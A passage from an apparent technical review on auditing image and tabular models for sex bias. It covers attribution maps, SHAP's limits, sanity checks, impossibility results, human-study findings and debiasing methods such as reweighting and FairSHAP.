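The region holds 3 + 1 + 5 + 3 = 12 of the 20 units of relevance, a share of 0.60. It covers 4 of the 16 cells, so a map with no pattern would give it 0.25. The CLEVR-XAI work also has a rank-based version of this measure, which takes as many of the highest-scoring cells as the region contains and calculates the share that fall inside it. Here, three of the top four do, which gives 0.75.

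Comparing a region's share of the relevance with its area is essential when men and women appear at different sizes. *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (Meister, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) reports that in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, people labelled female fill 18% of the image on average and people labelled male 13%, so even a random map would put more relevance on women's faces than on men's.

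The share also does not measure the total amount of relevance, so multiplying every number in the grid by ten leaves the share at 0.60. Negative scores can cancel positive ones and push the share above 1 or below 0, so the auditor should compute it from positive relevance alone.

It is hard to draw any conclusion from a set of attribution maps without a number of this kind. Deuschel and colleagues fine-tuned the last layers of a VGG-16 network to recognise facial movements such as a raised inner brow. They trained one version on 37 women, one on 37 men and one on a mixed group of 37, and tested each on ten people of each sex. The version trained on men had an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.55 on men and 0.44 on women. The version trained on women scored about the same on both, 0.56 and 0.55.

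Deuschel and colleagues then looked at relevance maps from the version trained on men. In one picture of a woman, her fringe counted as evidence against a raised brow. In another, the map highlighted her hair and chin as well as her forehead, and in a third it correctly highlighted the forehead. They could not tell from such maps whether the errors were related to sex. They suggest drawing boxes around the relevant parts of the face and adding up the positive relevance inside and outside them.

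### Doctors and nurses

Selvaraju and colleagues gave an early example of a saliency map that exposed sex-based bias. They fine-tuned a VGG-16 network, pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to tell doctors from nurses. The training data were the top 250 image search results for each occupation. The model did well on other images from the same search, but its accuracy on the test set was only 82%.

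The Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. The model had classified several female doctors as nurses and several male nurses as doctors. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. A model that called every man a doctor and every woman a nurse would have been right on 85.5% of such images, so good accuracy on them could not rule out this shortcut.

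Selvaraju and colleagues then added male nurses and female doctors to the training set, kept the number of images per class the same, and retrained the model. The retrained model was 90% accurate on a more balanced test set, and its maps highlighted white coats, stethoscopes and the short sleeves of nurses' uniforms. In one example both versions classified a nurse correctly, but the first version's map highlighted her face and the second's highlighted her sleeves, a difference that accuracy alone would not have shown.

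The case is good evidence that a map can help auditors decide where to look. It is weaker evidence that the bias went away, because Selvaraju and colleagues report only overall accuracy, not separate figures for men and women. The map also wasn't strictly necessary, since counting the men and women in the 500 training images would have revealed the imbalance.

*Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations* (Tong and Kagal, 2020) tested whether such maps can measure how biased a model is. Tong and Kagal collected their own pictures of doctors and nurses, with equal numbers of men and women, and fine-tuned five copies of AlexNet, another network pre-trained on ImageNet. Each copy's training set had a different ratio of men to women among the doctors and the reverse ratio among the nurses. For each copy, they examined 200 Grad-CAM maps by eye, 50 for each combination of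 sex and occupation. They counted a map as a sign of bias if it highlighted the face, head, hair or headwear specific to one sex, such as a hijab but not a surgical cap.

| Men to women among training doctors | Accuracy gap between the sexes (points) | Maps that signal bias, out of 200 | Gap in error rate among those maps (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:0 | 19.4 | 38 | 59.6 |
| 3:1 | 3.7 | 40 | 15.7 |
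| 1:1 | 4.0 | 32 | 10.8 |
| 1:3 | 9.2 | 36 | 17.6 |
| 0:1 | 25.9 | 38 | 39.3 |

Both gaps are averages over doctors and nurses. Tong and Kagal's summary gives an accuracy gap of 2.0 for the balanced model, but the gap calculated from the accuracies they list for each group is 4.0.

The accuracy gap varies sevenfold, but the number of maps that signal bias barely changes. If each set of 200 maps were a random sample, the difference between 32 and 40 would be about one standard error, which is well within chance. An auditor who saw only the balanced model's 32 maps could not tell that its training set was the least biased of the five.

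One reason may be that Tong and Kagal froze the convolutional layers, so all five models produced the same feature maps for a given picture and only Grad-CAM's weights on those maps could differ. Full fine-tuning might make the counts differ more.

The last column follows the accuracy gap better, though it puts the two most biased models in the wrong order. To compute its values, the auditor has to know each person's sex and true occupation, and an auditor who knows those can calculate the accuracy gap directly, without maps.

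Tong and Kagal had hoped that maps would at least save effort when several biases occur together. They trained a model to tell basketball players from volleyball players on data that overrepresented men and red jerseys among the basketball players. Most of the maps highlighted the jersey and shorts, and the effect of gender was difficult to estimate, evidently because a strong cue can hide a weaker one.

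### What a marked region leaves out

A region share for the face and hair treats everything else in the picture as neutral. Meister and colleagues showed how far this is from the truth. They trained networks to predict the gender label of people in COCO from altered images, and removed more and more of what a person would use to tell:

| What the classifier receives | AUC |
|---|---|
| The whole image | 0.934 |
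| The person on a black background | 0.927 |
| The background, with the person's exact shape blacked out | 0.796 |
| The person's silhouette | 0.748 |
| The background, with a rectangle over the person | 0.708 |
| The person's pose, rescaled and centred | 0.580 |
| The size and position of a box around the person | 0.580 |
| The average red, green and blue of the whole image | 0.580 |

A list of the objects in the picture, without any pixels, gave an AUC of 0.754. Skateboards and ties were associated with men, and handbags and hair driers with women. The colour result probably arises because many of the men are on grassy sports fields, while many of the women appear close up.

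These are leakage tests, so a model trained for some other task may not use any of these cues. But if a fine-tuned model did rely on sports fields, the audit would show little relevance on the face, and the auditor might pass the model. The auditor can mark more regions, such as clothing, objects and background, and report a share for each. Marking regions doesn't work for average colour, which depends equally on every pixel, and lighting and image quality raise the same problem.

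*Attention IoU* (2025) avoids some of the hand-marking by comparing attribution maps with each other. It measures how much the map for one attribute in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, overlaps with the map for the "Male" attribute, so the region associated with sex comes from the model. By this measure, blond hair had a link with "Male" that wavy hair lacked. The link went beyond any correlation in the dataset's labels, so an audit based on label counts would have missed it. Overlap only measures location, so two attributes can overlap at the hair even if they depend on different features of it.

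A map of a test image can't highlight something that isn't in the image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) demonstrates this with a network fine-tuned to tell sheep from cows on data in which a red patch appeared with the sheep. The network classified a sheep without a patch as a cow, and Grad-CAM could not show that the missing patch was the reason. The researchers then traced the decision to the training images that had influenced it most. They found sheep with the patch, and the maps of those images highlighted it. A model could misclassify a female doctor in the same way, because she isn't wearing a tie. The auditor should therefore also make maps for the men whom the model classifies correctly.

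### Whether the map depends on the model

A saliency map can look sensible but reveal almost nothing about the model. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested this by replacing a network's learned weights with random numbers, one layer after another from the output down, and comparing the maps before and after. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise its training images, and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network.

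Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which passes only positive gradients back through the network, hardly changed when the weights became random. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without training.

Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, but the signs of the scores had changed, and the rank correlation between signed maps dropped to about zero almost immediately. Two maps that look alike are therefore poor evidence that fine-tuning changed nothing, so an auditor should compare the signed scores.

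Later work has made these tests less decisive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task. When the researchers trained separate models to name different objects in the same images, even guided backpropagation passed. Binder and colleagues proved that random noise does very well on the usual measure, because two noisy maps never resemble each other. They also point out that a faithful map should keep some of its structure, because a patch of grass that the lower layers do not respond to stays irrelevant whatever happens in the layers above. In their own tests, which blurred parts of the image and recorded how the output changed, guided backpropagation and several forms of relevance propagation clearly beat Integrated Gradients.

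Randomisation therefore can't rank the methods, but an auditor can still use it to check the audit's own result. If the face gets 60% of the relevance in the fine-tuned model and 58% in a copy with random upper layers, the figure mostly reflects the picture and the lower layers, and shouldn't be attributed to fine-tuning. Covering the face and measuring the change in the class score is a useful second check, since it tests the model directly. Selvaraju and colleagues compared their maps with this kind of test on 2,510 images and found a rank correlation of only 0.254, compared with 0.168 for guided backpropagation.

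### Whether people can find the cue

Someone auditing a model for sex bias knows roughly what to look for but may not know which cue the model uses. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied how much knowing the cue matters. They trained models to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds, and planted a false cue in one class: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To confirm that the models relied on the cue, they added it to other images. They counted a model as biased if this switched its answer to the class with the planted cue more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it did so less than 10% of the time.

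When the researchers knew about the tag and used images that contained it, the maps highlighted it reasonably well. On the bone X-rays, their similarity to a perfect map was 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 is identical. But the maps of normal models also highlighted the tag, and their similarity to the map that a biased model should produce was 0.46 to 0.61. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background. These results cover plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of several noisy copies of an image. They do not cover Grad-CAM or relevance propagation.

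A map that highlights the face and hair may be a false alarm. Faces are prominent and full of edges, so a map may highlight them whether or not the model uses them. This could also be why Tong and Kagal found so many suspicious maps for their balanced model.

The study also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. For the biased classifier, the median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps. Telling people about possible false cues did not lower the rating among those who saw SmoothGrad maps. Only people who knew about the cues and used TCAV, a concept-based method, rejected the biased model, with a median rating of 2.

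Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the maps contain more information than people can see. For each planted cue, they trained 100 biased and 100 normal models on simple synthetic images. They then trained a separate classifier to tell from a single map which kind of model had produced it. On models it had not seen, the classifier was right 80% of the time for a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise over the whole image, compared with 50% for guessing. This qualifies the earlier result but is of little practical help, because the classifier learned from dozens of models with the same known cue, while an auditor usually has one fine-tuned model and an unknown cue.

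More recent methods search for the cue automatically. *DEXTER* (2025) generates images that a classifier responds to and describes them in words. For ImageNet's "dog sled" class, it showed that none of the five most important features included a sled. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, start from the model's mistakes. They split its internal representation into candidate concepts and compute which way each concept would have to move to correct each error. For example, if a model relies on long hair to recognise nurses, the nurses it misses will tend to have short hair, so correcting those errors raises the long-hair concept. The doctors it wrongly calls nurses will tend to have long hair, so correcting those errors lowers the concept, and a concept that shows both patterns is suspect.

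This method needs only the correct class of each image, so an auditor can use it when nobody has recorded sex. The auditor still has to work out what the concept means and whether it relates to sex.

### Looking inside the network

An auditor can also test a network's internal features instead of marking pixels. TCAV uses pictures of men and pictures of women to find the direction in the network's internal representation that separates them. It then counts how often a small step in that direction would raise the score for "doctor". Tong and Kagal tried it on their five models. The difference between the TCAV scores for men and women was 6.5 points in the balanced model and between 32.5 and 44 in the others, a much clearer separation than Grad-CAM gave. Yet the difference was 37.5 points in the model trained on three male doctors for every female one, although that model's accuracy gap was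 only 3.7 points. TCAV detected the skewed association with sex but did not measure how much harm it did.

Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, went further and removed parts of the network. They studied a large version of the image-and-text model CLIP without fine-tuning it. The network has 24 layers with 16 attention heads each. An attention head is a small unit that gathers information from different parts of the image. The network's final representation is a sum that includes a separate contribution from each of the 384 heads.

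The model sorted 25,416 photographs into 42 occupations with 64.3% accuracy. It misclassified 78.2% of the female doctors as nurses, compared with 39.4% of the male doctors. Yasser and colleagues measured such differences with Cramér's V. For a given occupation, it is 0 if the model's predictions are distributed the same way for both sexes and 1 if they differ completely. They averaged it over the occupations where the difference was statistically significant.

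CLIP places images and text in the same space, so the researchers could compare each head's average contribution for an occupation with phrases such as "doctor", "man" and "woman". They flagged heads that pointed clearly towards one demographic group and replaced each flagged head's contribution with its average over all images, so that it no longer varied from image to image. As a control, they did the same to four randomly chosen heads from the same layers and repeated this ten times.

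| | Accuracy | Cramér's V for gender |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.30% | 0.381 |
| Without the four flagged heads | 64.72% | 0.362 |
| Without four random heads (average) | 64.16% | 0.381 ± 0.002 |

The control shows that removing just any four heads would not have helped. The result is still somewhat circular, as Yasser and colleagues acknowledge, because they chose the thresholds for flagging heads using the same images that they report results on. They tried 2,400 combinations of thresholds and kept the one that lowered V the most without reducing accuracy. Luck in that search is unlikely to explain the whole effect. If random sets of heads vary by 0.002, the best of 2,400 would typically lower V by about 0.007, compared with the observed 0.019.

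The overall reduction is only 5% of the original value, so most of the measured bias lies outside the removed heads. The effect was much larger for doctors, where V fell from 0.399 to 0.212, and a single head in the last layer accounted for most of the drop. The model's accuracy for female doctors rose from 13.4% to 29.6%, while its accuracy for male doctors barely changed. However, accuracy for nurses fell by 5.4 points. Yasser and colleagues treat removing heads as a diagnosis and do not recommend it as a repair. For age, the same procedure removed three heads and lowered V only from 0.224 to 0.222.

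This is stronger evidence than a saliency map can give, because the researchers changed the model and observed its decisions. The method would need adapting for a fine-tuned classifier, because fine-tuning can break the match between CLIP's image and text representations, and text such as "woman" might no longer identify the right direction. An auditor could use example images instead, as TCAV does, and keep the comparison with random heads.

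## What a low or high score for sex does and does not show

Even if an auditor follows every step correctly and gets a reliable attribution score for sex, a low or high score does not show whether the model treats men and women fairly. Two small invented models illustrate this.

### A score of zero with a gap of 30 points

A bank's model approves anyone with five unbroken years of work and rejects everyone else. Of 100 male applicants, 70 have such a record, and of 100 female applicants, 40 do. The table has a sex column, but the model does not use it. The interventional SHAP score for sex is therefore zero for every applicant, while the selection-rate gap between men and women is 70/100 − 40/100 = 0.30.

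As in the earlier example with full-time workers, interventional SHAP attributes the whole gap to work history, and conditional SHAP would attribute half of it to sex. Neither method's scores show whether work history is a good reason to reject an applicant, because that depends on which applicants would repay.

If everyone with five unbroken years would repay and nobody else would, the bank makes no mistakes and both error-rate gaps are zero. Suppose instead that 70 of the women would repay, including 30 who took time off to raise children. The bank then approves all 70 men who would repay but only 40 of the 70 women, a true positive rate gap of 0.43. Each applicant's SHAP scores are the same in both cases because SHAP uses only the model's inputs and outputs, so an auditor needs the true outcomes to find the gap.

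A model that ignores the protected attribute can even produce a larger gap between groups than the one in the outcomes it predicts. *Attributing Fair Decisions with Attention Interventions* (Mehrabi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) uses an artificial dataset in which a protected attribute matches a second input 90% of the time. The outcome is positive for 70% of people with a 1 in the second input and 30% of people with a 0. As a result, 66% of one protected group and 34% of the other have positive outcomes, a gap of 32 percentage points. The most accurate rule approves everyone with a 1 in the second input, which is 90% of one group and 10% of the other, a gap of 80 points. Because this rule doesn't use the protected attribute, the attribute would get an interventional score of zero.

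Mehrabi and colleagues measure a feature's contribution to a gap more directly, by switching the feature off inside the network and recomputing the gap. They found that a proxy sometimes contributes more to the gap than the protected attribute does.

### A non-zero score with no gap

Suppose a training programme wants to admit everyone whose ability is at least 60 out of 100. It relies on a test that is accurate for men but understates women's ability by five points. Of 100 male and 100 female applicants, 50 of each meet that standard. Ten of those 50 women have an ability between 60 and 64, so they score between 55 and 59. One version of the model uses the raw test score, and the other adds five points for women.

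| | Raw test score | Five points added for women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified men admitted | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Qualified women admitted | 40 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| True positive rate gap | 0.20 | 0 |
| SHAP score for sex, each woman | 0 | +2.5 points |
| SHAP score for sex, each man | 0 | −2.5 points |

Neither version admits anyone unqualified, so the false positive rate gap is zero in both. An auditor who preferred the version with the lower score for sex would choose the one that wrongly rejects ten women.

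The score correctly measures direct use of sex, and a flip test would find the same five points. But the auditor can't tell from the score whether the correction is legal or justified. The score for sex would be the same if the test were accurate for both sexes and the five extra points let in women who were not able enough. To distinguish these cases, the auditor needs evidence about ability that does not come from the test.

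Statisticians call an input like sex in this example a suppressor. It has no link to the outcome, since equal numbers of men and women are qualified, but it improves predictions by removing a distortion from another input. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists attribution methods that give suppressors non-zero scores, including LIME, Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and both forms of SHAP. The article treats this as a fault because a reader may take a high score to mean that a feature is related to the outcome. Switching methods is unlikely to avoid the problem. In an audit of direct use, though, a non-zero score is correct because the model does use sex.

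### Retraining without the sex column

Papanikou and colleagues audited three random forests that predict high incomes from census data, then retrained them without the sex column. Sex then had a score of zero, but a gap between men and women remained.

| | Adult | California | Louisiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection-rate gap with sex as an input | 0.165 | 0.108 | 0.256 |
| Selection-rate gap without it | 0.152 | 0.064 | 0.129 |
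| Part of the gap that disappeared | 0.013 | 0.044 | 0.127 |
| SHAP difference for sex, before removal | 0.014 | 0.076 | 0.194 |
| LIME difference for sex, before removal | 0.132 | 0.116 | 0.216 |

The retrained forests cannot use sex directly, yet all three selection-rate gaps remained statistically significant. The gap shrank by half in Louisiana but by only 8% in Adult. Accuracy fell by one to three percentage points.

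The true positive rate gaps shrank more, from 0.093 to 0.063 in Adult, from 0.040 to 0.001 in California and from 0.195 to 0.043 in Louisiana. None of the remaining gaps was significant at the 5% level. An auditor who reported only true positive rates might conclude that removing the column had solved the problem in California, where a selection-rate gap of 0.064 remained.

When Papanikou and colleagues removed sex, the SHAP scores of features correlated with it rose. In Adult, these features were mainly marital status and relationship. In the other two datasets, the main correlate of sex is occupation. Removing a protected column does not always narrow the selection-rate gap. When they removed race instead, the gap between White and Black people in Adult widened from 0.099 to 0.102.

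Ranking the three datasets by the SHAP difference for sex gives the same order as ranking them by how much the gap shrank when the sex column was deleted, but not the same order as ranking them by the whole gap. This is plausibly because interventional SHAP measures the model's direct use of sex, which deleting the column ends. The match should not be exact, because a retrained forest can recover some of the lost information from proxies.

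Three cases can't establish a rule, however, and the datasets' order by LIME difference matches their order by the whole gap just as well. Papanikou and colleagues also tried DiCE, a method that looks for a changed version of a rejected case that the model would approve. DiCE changed the sex entry more often for women than for men, by 43 percentage points in Adult, 16 in Louisiana and 10 in California. Each of the three methods therefore ranks the datasets in a different order.

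### The Taiwanese credit data

If a low score for sex can hide a gap, an auditor may be tempted to look for bias in the proxies even when there is no gap. Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026) did this in *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, using records of 30,000 credit-card clients in Taiwan. They trained models to predict default without the client's sex as an input. They tested twelve configurations, which combined two kinds of model (logistic regression and boosted trees), three ways of compensating for the small number of defaulters, and two sets of inputs (with and without age, education and marital status).

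The credit models looked fair by the usual measures, with selection-rate and error-rate gaps near zero. Their accuracy was between 76% and 78%. Navya and colleagues then trained other models to predict sex from the remaining inputs, with an AUC of up to 0.65. They also found that the SHAP scores for age, education and marital status differed between men and women. They concluded that the credit models contain "significant hidden bias" that standard fairness measures miss.

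After the sex column was deleted, the remaining columns still held some information about sex, including purely financial ones such as the credit limit. A developer would therefore be wrong to claim that these models could not discriminate because they never received the client's sex.

The data don't show that the models discriminate. The highest of the twelve AUCs is 0.65, which is modest. More importantly, the leakage test was run on the inputs, not on the credit models' decisions. Decisions can reveal almost nothing about sex even when the inputs reveal a fair amount. For example, if a model approves 80% of men and 79% of women, guessing a client's sex from the decision alone gives an AUC of 0.505.

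The SHAP comparison is also weaker than it looks. Navya and colleagues compared the SHAP scores of men and women with a t-test, which gave t-values of 2.4 for education, −2.1 for marital status and −7.0 for age. If the test used all 30,000 clients, split equally by sex, even the largest difference, for age, would be about 0.08 standard deviations.

A difference in average scores also does not mean that the model treats the same fact differently for men and women. Navya and colleagues write that a low level of education pushes men towards a default prediction more strongly than women with the same education. A logistic regression without interaction terms cannot do this if sex is not an input, because it adds the same amount for a given level of education whatever the client's sex. The averages would still differ if the men and women in the data had different levels of education. Boosted trees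 could treat the two sexes differently through combinations of other inputs, but to show this the auditor would have to compare men and women with the same education.

Hidden discrimination is still possible, because the effects of two proxies can cancel out, as they did in the simulated credit data with the shopping score. To show it, the study would have to report the signed difference for every input and establish that at least one of them has no good justification. The near-zero gaps also need a closer look, because a model that never predicted default would have no gap. It would still be about 75% accurate, since by the study's figures about a quarter of the clients defaulted.

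### The impossibility results

The examples so far concern judging a model's fairness from a score. Inferring the model's behaviour from a score can fail too. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average or baseline output. It is linear if the scores for a sum of models are the sums of those models' scores.

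The idea behind the proof is easiest to see with a single input. Suppose a third of applicants work 20 hours a week, a third work 40 and a third work 45.

| | 20 hours | 40 hours | 45 hours | Average output | SHAP score at 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 | +0.2 |
| Model B | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | +0.2 |

A woman who works 40 hours gets the same output and the same SHAP score from models A and B. Working five more hours would help her under model A and hurt her under model B, but nobody could tell from the score which would happen.

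The theorem generalises this. A flexible enough class of models contains models with the same scores but opposite behaviour near the person in question. In the worst case, any rule for inferring the behaviour from the scores will therefore raise false alarms at least as often as it detects the behaviour, which is no better than guessing.

Neural networks are flexible enough for the theorem to apply, but linear models are not. The theorem also requires inputs that are continuous or have more than a few possible values, so as stated it covers proxies such as income and working hours but not a sex column with two possible values. It is a worst-case result, so it does not mean that scores are no better than guessing for a typical model.

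A column with two entries can still mislead. Suppose the four groups below are equally common and a model gives them these outputs:

| | Full-time | Part-time |
|---|---|---|
| Man | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Woman | 0.5 | 0.8 |

For a full-time man, sex contributes 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.10 if it is added before working hours and 0.70 − 0.60 = +0.10 if it is added after. These cancel, so his SHAP score for sex is zero, yet changing his sex entry would lower his output from 0.7 to 0.5. Full-time women also score zero, so an auditor who examined only full-time workers would find no sign of direct use. It shows up in the scores of part-time workers, which are −0.20 for men and +0.20 for women. If the features are independent, a score of zero for every possible row rules out direct use.

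*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) calls an explanation informative if it rules out at least some pattern of predictions for other people that the prediction alone would allow. By this standard, SHAP scores are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth and informative for trees with a known maximum depth. A person's SHAP scores depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for cases that share at least one exact value with that person. When all inputs are continuous, almost no two people share an exact value, so a deep enough tree can give everyone else any predictions without changing the scores. This remains true when any finite number of people have their predictions explained.

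This proof also assumes continuous inputs. In a table with a sex column, about half of the other people share any given person's entry, so the argument does not carry over directly. The standard is strict because it concerns what an auditor can rule out with certainty. Günther and colleagues leave merely probable conclusions to future work, and they accept that explanations are useful for exploring data and debugging code. Their result gives auditors a reason to ask the developer how complex the model is, for instance how deep its trees can grow.

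Comparing a model's scores before and after fine-tuning is also difficult because retraining alone can rearrange them. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that when features are correlated and interchangeable, no ranking can match each trained model, stay the same across retraining and put every pair of features in order. They also found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Two correlated, interchangeable features are equally likely to rank higher, depending on the random seed, so if marital status overtakes relationship after fine-tuning, the seed may be the cause.

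Caraker and colleagues conclude that SHAP audits for proxy discrimination are unreliable when features are correlated. If two features are close to interchangeable, either one is about equally likely to rank higher in a given trained model. This finding concerns the order of the features, not the size of the selection-rate gap. Averaging the scores of at least 25 trained models brought the rate of reversals below 1%, although interchangeable features then tie. An auditor who cannot run 25 rounds of fine-tuning can add up the scores of closely related features, since the total is likely to vary less than the individual scores.

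Attribution can still be useful despite these proofs, provided the auditor asks a narrow enough question. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, compare an explanation to a statistic such as a mean, which summarises something complicated and helps only when people know which question it answers. They argue that "Which features are important?" is too vague because different attribution methods answer it differently. By contrast, they count fairness measures among the statistics with a clear meaning.

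A non-zero interventional score, if computed exactly, shows only that the model responds to the sex entry for at least some inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question, then running the model on inputs chosen to answer it. For direct use of sex, this means a flip test. For proxies, attribution can still suggest which inputs to test.

### Whether people notice a proxy

Even a correct set of scores helps only if the people who read it recognise a proxy for sex. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested this with 350 people recruited online. They saw loan applications with a model's prediction and judged whether each applicant would repay on time. The applications came from the lending site Prosper, but the researchers added an invented gender or university to each and deliberately trained the models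 to be biased. Some participants saw a model that used gender directly, and others saw one that used the applicant's university and counted women's colleges against them. Both models predicted on-time repayment for 40% of the women and 60% of the men.

About 200 of the participants also saw a chart of how much each feature contributed to the prediction. Those who saw it were significantly more likely to recognise that the gender model was unfair, but the chart made no significant difference with the university model. Some participants took the model's bias as a fact about the college, and one wrote of an applicant from a women's college that she "didn't go to a good college".

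The charts also made the participants' own decisions less fair. With both models, people who saw a chart accepted significantly fewer women, while their accuracy rose. So those who saw the gender model's chart noticed the bias more often but still followed it more closely. Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations may help people rationalise an unfair prediction instead of challenging it.

Halfway through, the researchers told everyone that the model favoured men. Some of those with the university model also learned how strongly each university was associated with women. The effects depended on whether people had the charts:

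- Without charts, learning about the bias alone changed nothing significantly. Learning about the universities as well made people see the university model as less fair, but their decisions did not become significantly fairer.
- With charts, people with the university model accepted more women after learning about the bias, whether or not they also learned about the universities. Those who learned both saw the model as less fair, and accuracy fell by about one percentage point.

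This improvement mostly offset the harm the charts had done. People who had both the charts and the extra information recognised the bias more often than people who had neither, but their decisions were not significantly fairer.

These participants were not auditors, judged ten applicants at a time, and were not told to look for unfairness until the second half, so a professional checking for sex bias would probably notice more. But a women's college is an unusually obvious proxy, and a gap in work history or a low credit limit would be harder to recognise. An auditor can easily provide the information that helped participants see the proxy by putting a figure beside each attribution score for how strongly that input is associated with sex.

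## Removing the bias

A developer can try to reduce a model's bias by changing the fine-tuning data, the inputs, the training loss, the network's internal features or the decision threshold. Repeating the fine-tuning with a few random seeds before choosing is worthwhile, because the measured bias can vary by chance between runs. In *Intra-Processing Methods for Debiasing Neural Networks*, Savani, White and Govindarajulu (2020) trained the same network on the Adult census data with ten seeds. Accuracy barely varied (0.855, with a standard deviation of 0.002), but the true positive rate gap between men and women averaged 0.082 with a standard deviation of 0.017. If the gap falls by 0.02 in a single run after a remedy is applied, the drop could therefore be due to chance.

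### Changing the fine-tuning data

Rebalancing breaks the link between sex and the correct answer in the training examples. Suppose a developer has 1,000 photographs for telling doctors from nurses: 400 male doctors, 100 female doctors, 100 male nurses and 400 female nurses. Cutting every group to 100 removes the link but discards 600 pictures. The alternative is to keep them all and weight each one in the loss:

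w = P(sex) × P(occupation) / P(sex and occupation)

Male doctors and female nurses get a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.4 = 0.625, and female doctors and male nurses get 2.5. All four groups now count equally, but the 200 pictures of female doctors and male nurses carry half the total weight, so the model may memorise them.

This is the first remedy to try when an audit traces the bias to a skewed training set, as it did for the doctors and nurses. Adding new photographs of the rare groups is better than giving the old ones extra weight. Generated photographs are less dependable. *Towards Accuracy-Fairness Paradox* (2020) reports that CycleGAN, a network that converts pictures of one group into pictures of another, had only limited success in reducing gender bias on CelebA.

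Rebalancing can't repair wrong labels. If loan officers used to underrate women, a sample with equal numbers of men and women still contains their biased judgements. Rebalancing also does little about bias in frozen layers, as Salman and colleagues found.

### FairSHAP

Instead of adding or removing whole examples, a developer can alter single entries. Bian (2025), in *FairSHAP*, uses attribution to choose which entries of a training table to change:

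1. Train a model on the original table, with sex as an input.
2. Match each person with the most similar person of the other sex who has the same true outcome.
3. Run a flip test on everyone and record the change in output, |f(x, man) − f(x, woman)|.
4. Use Shapley values to split the difference between a person's change and the match's change among the inputs.
5. Wherever an input's share is 0.05 or more, replace the person's entry with the match's entry.
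6. Retrain the model on the altered table.

The procedure never alters the sex column. The flip-test change is the same whichever sex the table records, so that column's share is always zero.

Bian tested the method with boosted trees on five datasets. German Credit contains ratings of loan applicants, Census Income KDD is a second census table, and Default Credit contains the Taiwanese credit-card records. "No sex" means the developer deleted the sex column.

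| | Selection-rate gap: original | No sex | FairSHAP | True positive rate gap: original | No sex | FairSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.051 | 0.052 | 0.030 | 0.129 | 0.152 | 0.113 |
| COMPAS | 0.155 | 0.108 | 0.133 | 0.124 | 0.084 | 0.099 |
| Adult | 0.181 | 0.177 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.068 | 0.039 |
| Census Income KDD | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Default Credit | 0.034 | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.035 | 0.024 | 0.022 |

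Accuracy never fell by more than one percentage point. The result is clearest on Adult, because FairSHAP changed only 0.12% of its entries. When Bian replaced about as many entries at random with values from the matched people, Adult's selection-rate gap stayed at 0.182, so the Shapley values did pick out entries that affected the gap.

The evidence from the other datasets is weaker. In German Credit, the standard deviation of the FairSHAP gap across the five test runs (0.035) is larger than the gap itself, and Census Income KDD had almost no gap to remove. In COMPAS and Default Credit, deleting the sex column narrowed the selection-rate gap more than FairSHAP did. Deleting the column also stops the model from using sex directly, whereas FairSHAP lowered the average flip-test change in Adult only from 0.032 to 0.027. FairSHAP makes most sense when sex must remain an input and the developer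 wants to change the data as little as possible. It is slow on large tables because it needs Shapley values for every row.

Bian also proves that the gap in average output between men and women can't exceed the average flip-test change plus a measure of how much their other inputs differ. Even if a developer reduces the flip-test change to zero, differences in the other inputs can still allow a wide gap.

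### Dropping sex without promoting its proxies

Deleting an input is the simplest repair. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (2018) defines a proxy as a part of the model that both influences the output and is associated with the protected attribute. A developer should check both conditions before deleting an input. Deleting one the model hardly uses won't narrow the gap, and deleting one with no link to sex may only reduce accuracy.

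Deleting sex as an input often leaves much of the gap in place, as the retrained census forests showed, partly because the model relies on proxies instead. *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* (Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra, 2022) explains how models come to use proxies and how to prevent it. In its example, loan clerks set an interest rate from the applicant's salary and race. The data also include the applicant's neighbourhood, which the clerks ignore but which correlates with race. A model trained without the race column learns to use the neighbourhood instead, and gives it more weight when the correlation is stronger.

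Their remedy is to keep the protected attribute during training and average it out afterwards:

ŷ(x) = P(man) × f(x, man) + P(woman) × f(x, woman)

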